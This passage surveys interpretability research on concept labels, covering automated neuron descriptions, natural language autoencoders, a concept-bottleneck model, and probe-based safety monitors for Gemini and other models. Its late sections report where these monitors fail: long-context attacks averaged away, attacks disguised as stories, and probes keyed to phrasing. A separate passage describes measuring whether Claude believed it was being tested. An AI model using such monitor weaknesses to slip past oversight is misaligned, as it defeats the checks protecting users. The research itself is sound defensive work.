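Language models can do this kind of annotation at scale. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), ChatGPT was given concept names and judged whether texts expressed them. It also proposed new concepts, such as the soundtrack for film reviews. The paper treats these labels as noisy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trains a dedicated annotator that can label any text with concepts from a fixed library. In both cases the labels come from the text and the concept's name, so a probe trained on them can fail. In AxBench, sparse autoencoder units chosen by their descriptions detected concepts much less well than units chosen with labelled examples, which suggests that such a probe may well fail.

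When a language model both names the clusters and annotates the new text, the same mistake can affect both steps. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Yu and colleagues had Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek rank clusters, and measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges give the same order. W averaged between 0.62 and 0.78 in eight of nine settings and 0.30 in the ninth, which used Llama 2 and news topics. Three judges ranking at random would average about 0.33, so in that setting the models agreed no more than by chance, though the comparison is inexact because the rankings could include ties. Even high agreement could reflect a shared bias toward meaning over grammar, which only a comparison with human labels would reveal.

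An easier change is to keep all occurrences of a word on the same side of the split between training and test data, which would prevent the probe from succeeding by memorising words. Another is to find a cluster in one model and probe for it in a second, which would show whether the grouping depends on the first model. Mousi and colleagues suggest using their collection to compare models, and they report probes for several. However, if the labels depend only on the word, the second model can pass this test just because its vectors also identify words.

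None of these tests shows that a model uses a concept. The removal test that Yu and colleagues used to compare three clustering methods measures use. Across the three methods, removal changed the confidence of RoBERTa, which they had trained on each task, by 0.47 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. It changed the confidence of Llama 2, which they only prompted, by 0.01 to 0.12. The test uses a cluster's vectors but not its label, so a wrong label would not change the result.

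## Free-text descriptions of single neurons

Language models can also label single neurons, usually with a phrase or sentence about what activates them. Such a description can be tested directly against the neuron's activations, unlike the name of a cluster. For example, if the description "terms related to reinforcement learning" is correct, the neuron should be active on "off-policy" in a new text and inactive on "yesterday". The neurons in this section are MLP activations.

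### Describe, simulate and compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure, and *Autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* gives further details from a later replication of it. For each neuron, there are four steps:

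1. Run 50,000 short texts through the model and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Give five of these to GPT-4, with the activation of every token on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description and some other texts to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts the activation of every token.
4. Compare the predictions with the true activations.

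The simulator's prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 8 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the predicted activation is 7.4. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations:

$$\rho = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - \mu_a)(s_i - \mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s},$$

where $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ the simulated one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample of texts might not activate them at all. Bills and colleagues therefore often used five texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, a scheme called top-and-random sampling.

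The scores were low, averaging 0.151 according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8 and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

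Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the average score rose to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. This comparison favours the directions because they were optimised for the score.

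A high correlation doesn't show that the description captures what matters to the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test for this, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs. If $m(x)$ stands for the model's predictions on text $x$, $m_s(x)$ for its predictions with simulated activations and $m_\mu(x)$ for its predictions with the neuron fixed at its average, the score is

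$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m_s(x)\,\|\,m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m_\mu(x)\,\|\,m(x))\big]}.$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's predictions unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the neuron's average activation. This test took too much compute for routine use, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

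### False positives, false negatives and causal effect

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them as if they were definitions. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated on it. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description.

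On average, only 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the text that activated it fit the description (recall). A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, was not active on "herself". The descriptions were still informative, since their F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when neurons and descriptions were paired at random. The test counted any activation above zero, which was strict because GPT-4 had based its descriptions on the strongest activations.

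Huang and colleagues explain how a description can be half wrong and still have a near-perfect correlation. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the mistake almost never affects the score.

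Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They copied activations this way for groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, in tasks such as changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

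Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons in most tasks, and somewhat more in tasks with numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a far greater effect, so the model contained suitable neurons that choosing by description had missed. Even so, it took hundreds of neurons to change the output. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron was enough, although Arora and colleagues later found a single neuron that was enough for questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B.

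### Descriptions for every neuron in Llama

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 chat model. Activations in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so they produced two sets of descriptions for each neuron, one for each sign. They marked the tokens with the strongest activations with double curly brackets instead of listing a number for every token, which led to better descriptions. Their explainer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, wrote 25 candidates for each set, and a fine-tuned Llama model simulated the activations from each candidate to find the best one.

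Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about capital letters scored 0.28 and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The highest-scoring description, at 0.86, listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ". The neuron apparently responds to the letters "ab" in different alphabets.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and those of a human expert 0.55. The expert could revise each description after seeing its score but wrote only about three per neuron, far fewer than 25. The simulator was also trained on descriptions similar to those it scored. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, averaging 0.38 against the expert's 0.34, but both averages were lower than before. Because scores depend on the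 simulator, the 0.61 is not comparable with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL.

The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder units for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### Altering the labels to test the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) asked which scores can distinguish a good description from one that is too narrow or too broad. They treat every description as a set of labels, one for each input, marking whether the concept is present. In their example, a neuron that is active on pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. IoU, one of the ranking methods that Fan and colleagues compared, here measures the overlap between the pictures with the label and those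 that activate the neuron.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the description "animal" gets the same recall as "pet", and "dog" gets the same precision. Two sanity checks test metrics for these weaknesses. The missing labels test removes a random half of a correct description's labels, and the extra labels test doubles their number by adding labels to random inputs. Both changes make the description worse, so a reliable metric's score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to 18 metrics, using neurons and other units from vision and language models. For ten of the metrics, the table gives the percentage of units whose score fell by more than 0.001.

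| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4 | 99.9 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 | 60.3 | No |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | No |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | No |
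| Difference between averages | 59.8 | 99.3 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | No |

To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% in both tests and in a second version of them that used simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. Only the five metrics marked "Yes" passed, out of 18.

The problem with the scores of Bills and colleagues is therefore the sampling, not the correlation, which is sound. Suppose a neuron is active on 2,000 of a million texts, and its description matches those texts and 2,000 others on which the neuron is inactive. Over all the texts, treating both the neuron and the labels as on or off, the correlation is about 0.71. But a random sample of 25 texts has only a 5% chance of including any of the wrongly matched texts, and the top texts include none, so the top-and-random score will usually be perfect.

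Most of the failures involve rare concepts. One measure that fails is the difference between averages, which Probeless uses to rank neurons. Removing half of a rare concept's labels at random hardly changes a neuron's average activation on the texts that keep their labels or on all the others. The measure would therefore rate "adverbs of frequency" about as highly as "adverbs" for a neuron that responds equally to all adverbs.

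The tests also apply to human judgements. If people see only the texts that activate a neuron most and judge whether a description fits them, this measures only recall, so a description that is too broad will do well. Ratings of cluster names have the same weakness if the raters see only the words in the cluster. Generating texts from a description favours descriptions that are too narrow, because the generated texts are only some of those that fit.

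Oikarinen and colleagues regard these tests as a minimum requirement. They also measured how well each metric separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones for units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Ordinary correlation did best, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and top-and-random correlation scored 0.66. A good metric can still give high scores to descriptions of something the model never learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) studied sparse autoencoders and reports that automatic scores do not separate trained models from random ones.

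### NeuronScope and neurons with several meanings

A single description will be incomplete if a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, try to give such a neuron several descriptions. GPT-4o first writes long drafts based on the texts that activate the neuron most, then splits the drafts into single statements. A clustering algorithm groups statements with similar meanings and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each chosen statement in up to five rounds of eight candidates and keeps the version with the highest simulation score.

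Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and just over two in the other two models. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama.

These results don't show that splitting helps, because the only numerical baseline, NeuronScope without the rewriting step, also splits the drafts. Part of the gain may also come from selecting the best of up to 40 candidates, since the definition of the score suggests that Liu and colleagues computed the final scores on the same texts they used for the selection. Choi and colleagues found that after choosing the best of 25, scores were 0.04 lower on average on fresh texts.

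The number of meanings is also doubtful, because NeuronScope splits the drafts rather than the activations. For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama, Choi and colleagues' method had described US towns such as Corvallis, Rolla and Pullman, often linked to a university. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one concept, and the missing and extra labels tests concern this difference.

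Mistakes can survive the process. One draft description of another neuron was about words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions them. The final six do include another draft's claim that the neuron responds to oddly placed double curly brackets. NeuronScope marks active tokens with these brackets, as Choi and colleagues did, so GPT-4o probably mistook the highlighting for part of the text.

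### Sentences compared with fixed labels

Free text can describe patterns that no tag set includes, such as the letters "ab" in different alphabets. Choi and colleagues also found a neuron that was strongly positive on text about the eastern side of a region or country and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. A fixed list of labels would include this contrast only if a researcher had thought of it in advance.

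Free-text descriptions are harder to score than labels from a tagged corpus. The corpus already records which words are adverbs, for example, but somebody has to decide which texts fit a description. Huang and colleagues found the vague phrase "related to" in over 30% of GPT-4's descriptions. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food, or only the ingredients of pizza. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. Each reading leads to a different score for the same neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for describing neurons.

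*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes each neuron with a graph. For each text that strongly activates the neuron, a program finds the shortest stretch that still produces at least half the activation. It then replaces one token at a time to see which ones matter, and tries likely substitutes. The graph shows the words that activate the neuron and the earlier words they depend on, for example "except" after certain other words. A computer can search and compare these graphs exactly, and use them to predict activations without a simulator. Building them for a small six-layer model took about 48 hours on one GPU. But a graph of tokens can't easily express a topic like reinforcement learning, which a sentence can describe in a few words.

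### Putting whole activation vectors into words

Some newer methods describe the model's whole representation of a token at once. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models at Anthropic to do this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes their method in detail. Each pair consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer is a copy of the language model under study. It receives the representation, a vector $h$, in place of a word's starting vector and writes a description made up of a few short fragments. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's lower layers and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original vector from this text alone.

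Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Nothing in this objective requires readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries of the preceding text, written by Claude, and later penalised it for moving too far from that style. They report the fraction of variance explained,

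$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. For three Claude models, FVE was about 0.6 to 0.8, so the squared error was 20% to 40% of what one would get by always guessing the average.

The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating such a user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated. In another case, the description at the end of a line of verse indicated that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference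 to the model's activations. Claude then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time.

### Sufficient for reconstruction, but not necessarily true

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the vector. Suppose a description contains two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Replacing the second, which is about what the state does, with a false claim would change the score only to the extent that the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. Altering the state could distinguish the second claim from its false replacement, because the two imply different outputs.

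The obvious objection is that changing a description in the "mouse" experiment changed what Claude wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words affect the reconstruction and that the state has a causal link to the output. But the evidence for that link came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual claims by deleting them from descriptions and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, which suggests some pressure towards accuracy. However, deleting false claims on a related subject increased it more than deleting unrelated false claims, so a claim can help the reconstruction just by being close to the truth. Both trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the input text, not the model's reasoning. The rate of invented details stayed flat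 during training.

It is disputed whether training improves the descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that they become more informative as reconstruction improves. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a smaller experiment with an autoencoder that started out with plausible descriptions, in which plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs, for example, would count as implausible in this test.

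Simulation scores have the same limitation, since they test whether a description predicts a neuron's activations, not whether it explains what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences, and both descriptions would predict the same activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes a score based on the effects of changing a unit, and reports that this approach can explain some sparse autoencoder units that other methods miss.

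Šekrst and Geld's objection matters most when there is no independent way to check a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to measure whether Claude believed it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. The measure rose and fell as expected when they made prompts more or less realistic, and when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. But the results would have been the same if the model's internal state had reflected only how artificial the prompt looked.

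## Concept labels in training and in deployed monitors

The studies so far used labels to describe models that were already trained. Labels can also be used in training, so that a model computes its predictions partly from named concepts, or in a monitor that flags dangerous requests to a deployed model. A wrong label then changes what the model learns or whose requests are refused.

### A list of 33,000 concepts

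*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents a set of concept labels for 1.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code, and a model trained on those labels. The Guide Labs team annotated the text with a system called Atlas. Existing lists of concepts were too narrow or consisted of single words, so the team built a new list from the text itself.

The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually about 150 tokens long, and had the language model Mistral-Small-3.1 tag every chunk. For example, a passage about rare Pokémon got tags for its subject ("gaming"), purpose ("informational-guide") and details ("streaks"). This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The team turned each distinct tag into a vector and used K-means to group the vectors into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster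 belonged together. About 17,000 clusters failed, and Mistral named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, and the team then added just over 120 labels for tone, demographic groups and safety-related subjects.

This procedure avoids the circularity in Mousi and colleagues' probes because its clusters come from tags for texts, not from the activations of the model that later learns the concepts. That model can therefore fail to learn them.

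To label the whole corpus, the team trained a smaller annotator on 2.3 million chunks. The training data recorded which concepts a chunk contained but never confirmed that one was absent, so the team had to treat missing labels as unknown. On new chunks, a language model rated the relevance of the annotator's labels at 2.94 on average, on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 3.50 for labels derived directly from Mistral's tags. The team counts a 2 as a success, meaning the concept is at least minimally present, so many labels probably name something marginal in the text. The ratings also don't account for concepts the annotator missed.

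### What the human study tested

Mistral could have given a fluent name to a cluster in which people would see nothing. To check this, Guide Labs ranked the words in each concept's chunks by their lift,

$$\mathrm{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)},$$

which is the word's frequency in those chunks divided by its frequency overall. If "goalkeeper" is one word in 1,000 in chunks about football and one in 100,000 overall, for example, its lift is 100.

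In the first phase, nine people saw only the high-lift words for some of 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5 in 55% of cases and 1 or 2 in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same words, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, the names from the first phase 3.50, and the names of two similar but different concepts 2.72 and 2.08.

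Including wrong names makes this a better test than asking whether a single name looks acceptable. But the second phase covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the list. The wrong names belonged to neighbouring concepts, so the study doesn't show whether people would have rejected a name that was too broad. The raters also saw words rather than texts, so they couldn't check whether the annotator had given the names to the right chunks.

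### A model that computes with named concepts

Guide Labs used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that learns to fill in hidden tokens. A module between its last layer and its output splits each token's representation $h$ into parts. For every named concept $c$ it computes an activation $k_c$ between 0 and 1, much as a probe would, and multiplies it by a learned direction $K_c$. The output layer receives

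$$\bar{h} = \sum_c k_c K_c + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon,$$

where the second sum covers about 100,000 concepts without names and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$. The score of a possible word $y$ is $\bar{h} \cdot W_y$, so each concept contributes exactly $k_c (K_c \cdot W_y)$. If a concept for cooking has an activation of 0.8 and $K_c \cdot W_y$ is 2.5 for "oven", it adds 2 to that word's score. Steerling therefore uses its concept activations by design, which an ordinary probe can't guarantee.

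The labels apply to chunks, but the activations belong to tokens. Training therefore compares each label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the chunk:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

For activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training reduces the error on these labels together with the error on the hidden words. At first, the team always replaced the predicted activations with the true labels when computing $\bar{h}$. They reduced this to half the time during the main training and to zero in a shorter second stage. The replacement protects the model from poor early predictions and makes the activations less likely to pick up information unrelated to the label.

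### The cost in performance

The clearest evidence of how the module affects performance comes from smaller models that Guide Labs trained with and without it. As computing power increased, prediction error fell at least as fast with the module as without it, so the performance penalty does not seem to grow. Some of the faster improvement occurs because the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling, which puts the smallest models at a disadvantage. The team also kept $\varepsilon$ because removing it, which would force every prediction through the concepts, reduced performance too much.

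On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six older open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. After instruction tuning, Steerling fell further behind, scoring 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 51.7% to 55.4% for the three strongest older models. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the labels on the scores, because the training data and the type of model also differ.

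### Whether the names remain true

The sum gives each concept's exact contribution, but it doesn't show what the concept means. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The sum would still give the concept's correct contribution to a word's score, but the label "sports" would be incomplete. Klein's readouts of "service" that also responded to food had similarly incomplete labels.

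The team's figures are weaker evidence on this point than they appear. Concepts account for 88% of the size of the word scores, but this includes unnamed concepts. The average label error across all concepts is 0.002. The annotator's ratings suggest roughly eight labels per chunk. If that is typical, giving every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would produce an error of about 0.0022, so a low average error mostly reflects how rare each concept is.

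The words that each concept's direction promotes most are better evidence. A language model rated how well these words fit the concept's name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5, although the main training never linked the names to particular words.

Adding a concept's direction to the model's activations should also make the model write about that concept. After the main training, this made concepts more prominent than prompting for them did (1.07 against 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 2), but the writing was worse (0.97 against 1.59). Roughly a third of concepts did not become active at any strength, which the team describes as a problem with less frequent concepts. In a second stage, the team trained the model to respond to such edits and to produce the concept's high-lift words. The combined score for prominence and quality rose from 1.02 to 1.15, about the same as prompting the earlier version.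 Some of the gain may come from these words, since the training rewarded them directly. Editing a text so that only one property changes, as Klein did, would test the concept labels more strictly.

### Probes that monitor Gemini

A monitor may need only one label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having a second language model read every request can double the cost of a service, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model already computes.

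A request can contain a million tokens, and the probe has to combine their scores into one. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 on each, and the 999,900 harmless tokens around it score −1. The average is −0.9994, and the attack passes. Taking the highest score would catch it, but a million harmless tokens also provide a million chances of a false alarm. An attention probe instead learns a weight for each token and takes a weighted average over the whole request. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected does this within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

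$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j},$$

where $s_j$ is a token's score and $a_j$ its weight.

The probes were trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. Cybersecurity experts had collected and labelled the attacks, and most of the harmless examples came from ordinary use of Gemini. Including long requests made training take 22 times as much computation, so the researchers used them to test most of the probes but not to train them. To make long attacks, they placed an attack request before, after or among large amounts of public code.

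The table gives error rates in per cent. The weighted error also covers other tests, and it counts a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long requests | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
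| Attention probe, trained on long requests too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Highest token scores | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Best stretch of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 3.71 |

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash had the lowest weighted error, at 2.04%, although Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes, with an error of 2.50%, beat every language model. When they counted missed attacks a fifth as heavily, the best probe came out ahead, with an error of 0.87% against 1.32% for Flash.

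Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone, though the margins of error are wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed those with middling scores, about 8% of requests, to Flash. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini.

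### Near-perfect probes that fail on new data

Probes can also fail on short requests that come from a different dataset than the one they were trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests, using the last token's representation in the last layer. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for two of the seven models.

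| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTails | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so a score of 0% means the probe classified every request as harmless. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, so the datasets differ enough in wording for a probe to score well without detecting harm. Wang and colleagues tested only the probes on new data, so the two methods can't be compared there.

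In a test of what the probes had learned, GPT-4o made harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the sentences, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests are phrased. They also responded to single words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process".

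The recovery after rewording is weaker evidence than the earlier fall, because the probes classified most harmful requests from new datasets as harmless and may do the same with almost any unfamiliar phrasing.

### Labels, training examples or representations

A monitor can fail because its labels are wrong, because its training examples reward a shortcut, or because the representation lacks the needed information. Wang and colleagues give good evidence of a shortcut, since changing the layer or the kind of classifier made little difference, but rephrasing the requests made a large one.

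A fault in the representation is harder to rule out. Three of the models, when asked directly whether a request was harmful, answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, so they can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But asking the question changes the model's activations, so the last token of the bare request may not contain the answer in a form that a simple probe can extract. Training probes on many datasets and testing them on a held-out one would help to settle this.

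For long requests, the Gemini results show that the fault was in the probe's design rather than in the labels or the representation. Choosing the best stretch of ten tokens cut missed attacks from 88% to 3%, with the same model and no long training examples. The activations must therefore have contained the information, and the attention probe lost it by averaging over the whole request.

Neither study has other people relabel the data to check its labels, though Kramár and colleagues suspect errors in theirs. Labels matter most where people can disagree about what a concept covers, as with the subjects in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026). Three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three subjects: the environment, social matters and corporate governance. The table compares accuracy in per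 cent.

| Method | Environment | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Best linear probe | 95.1 | 92.2 | 86.4 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

Linear probes also beat the models' own yes-or-no answers in all 12 comparisons, by 6.1 points on average. Wang and colleagues found the reverse on new data. The probes probably did better here because the training and test sentences came from the same sources and expert annotators. A probe can learn which sentences these experts count as examples of the concept, while a model answering a question has only a definition. With just 100 labelled sentences, the probe already matched the model's own answer in eight of the 12 comparisons.

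On governance, the probe beat word counts by less than a point. The labels may be less consistent there, the models may represent the subject poorly, or the vocabulary may be so distinctive that counting words works nearly as well. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Hazenoot and colleagues found that some of the probe's confident errors were on sentences whose labels were arguable. Having new experts relabel the sentences the probe got wrong would show how common this is.
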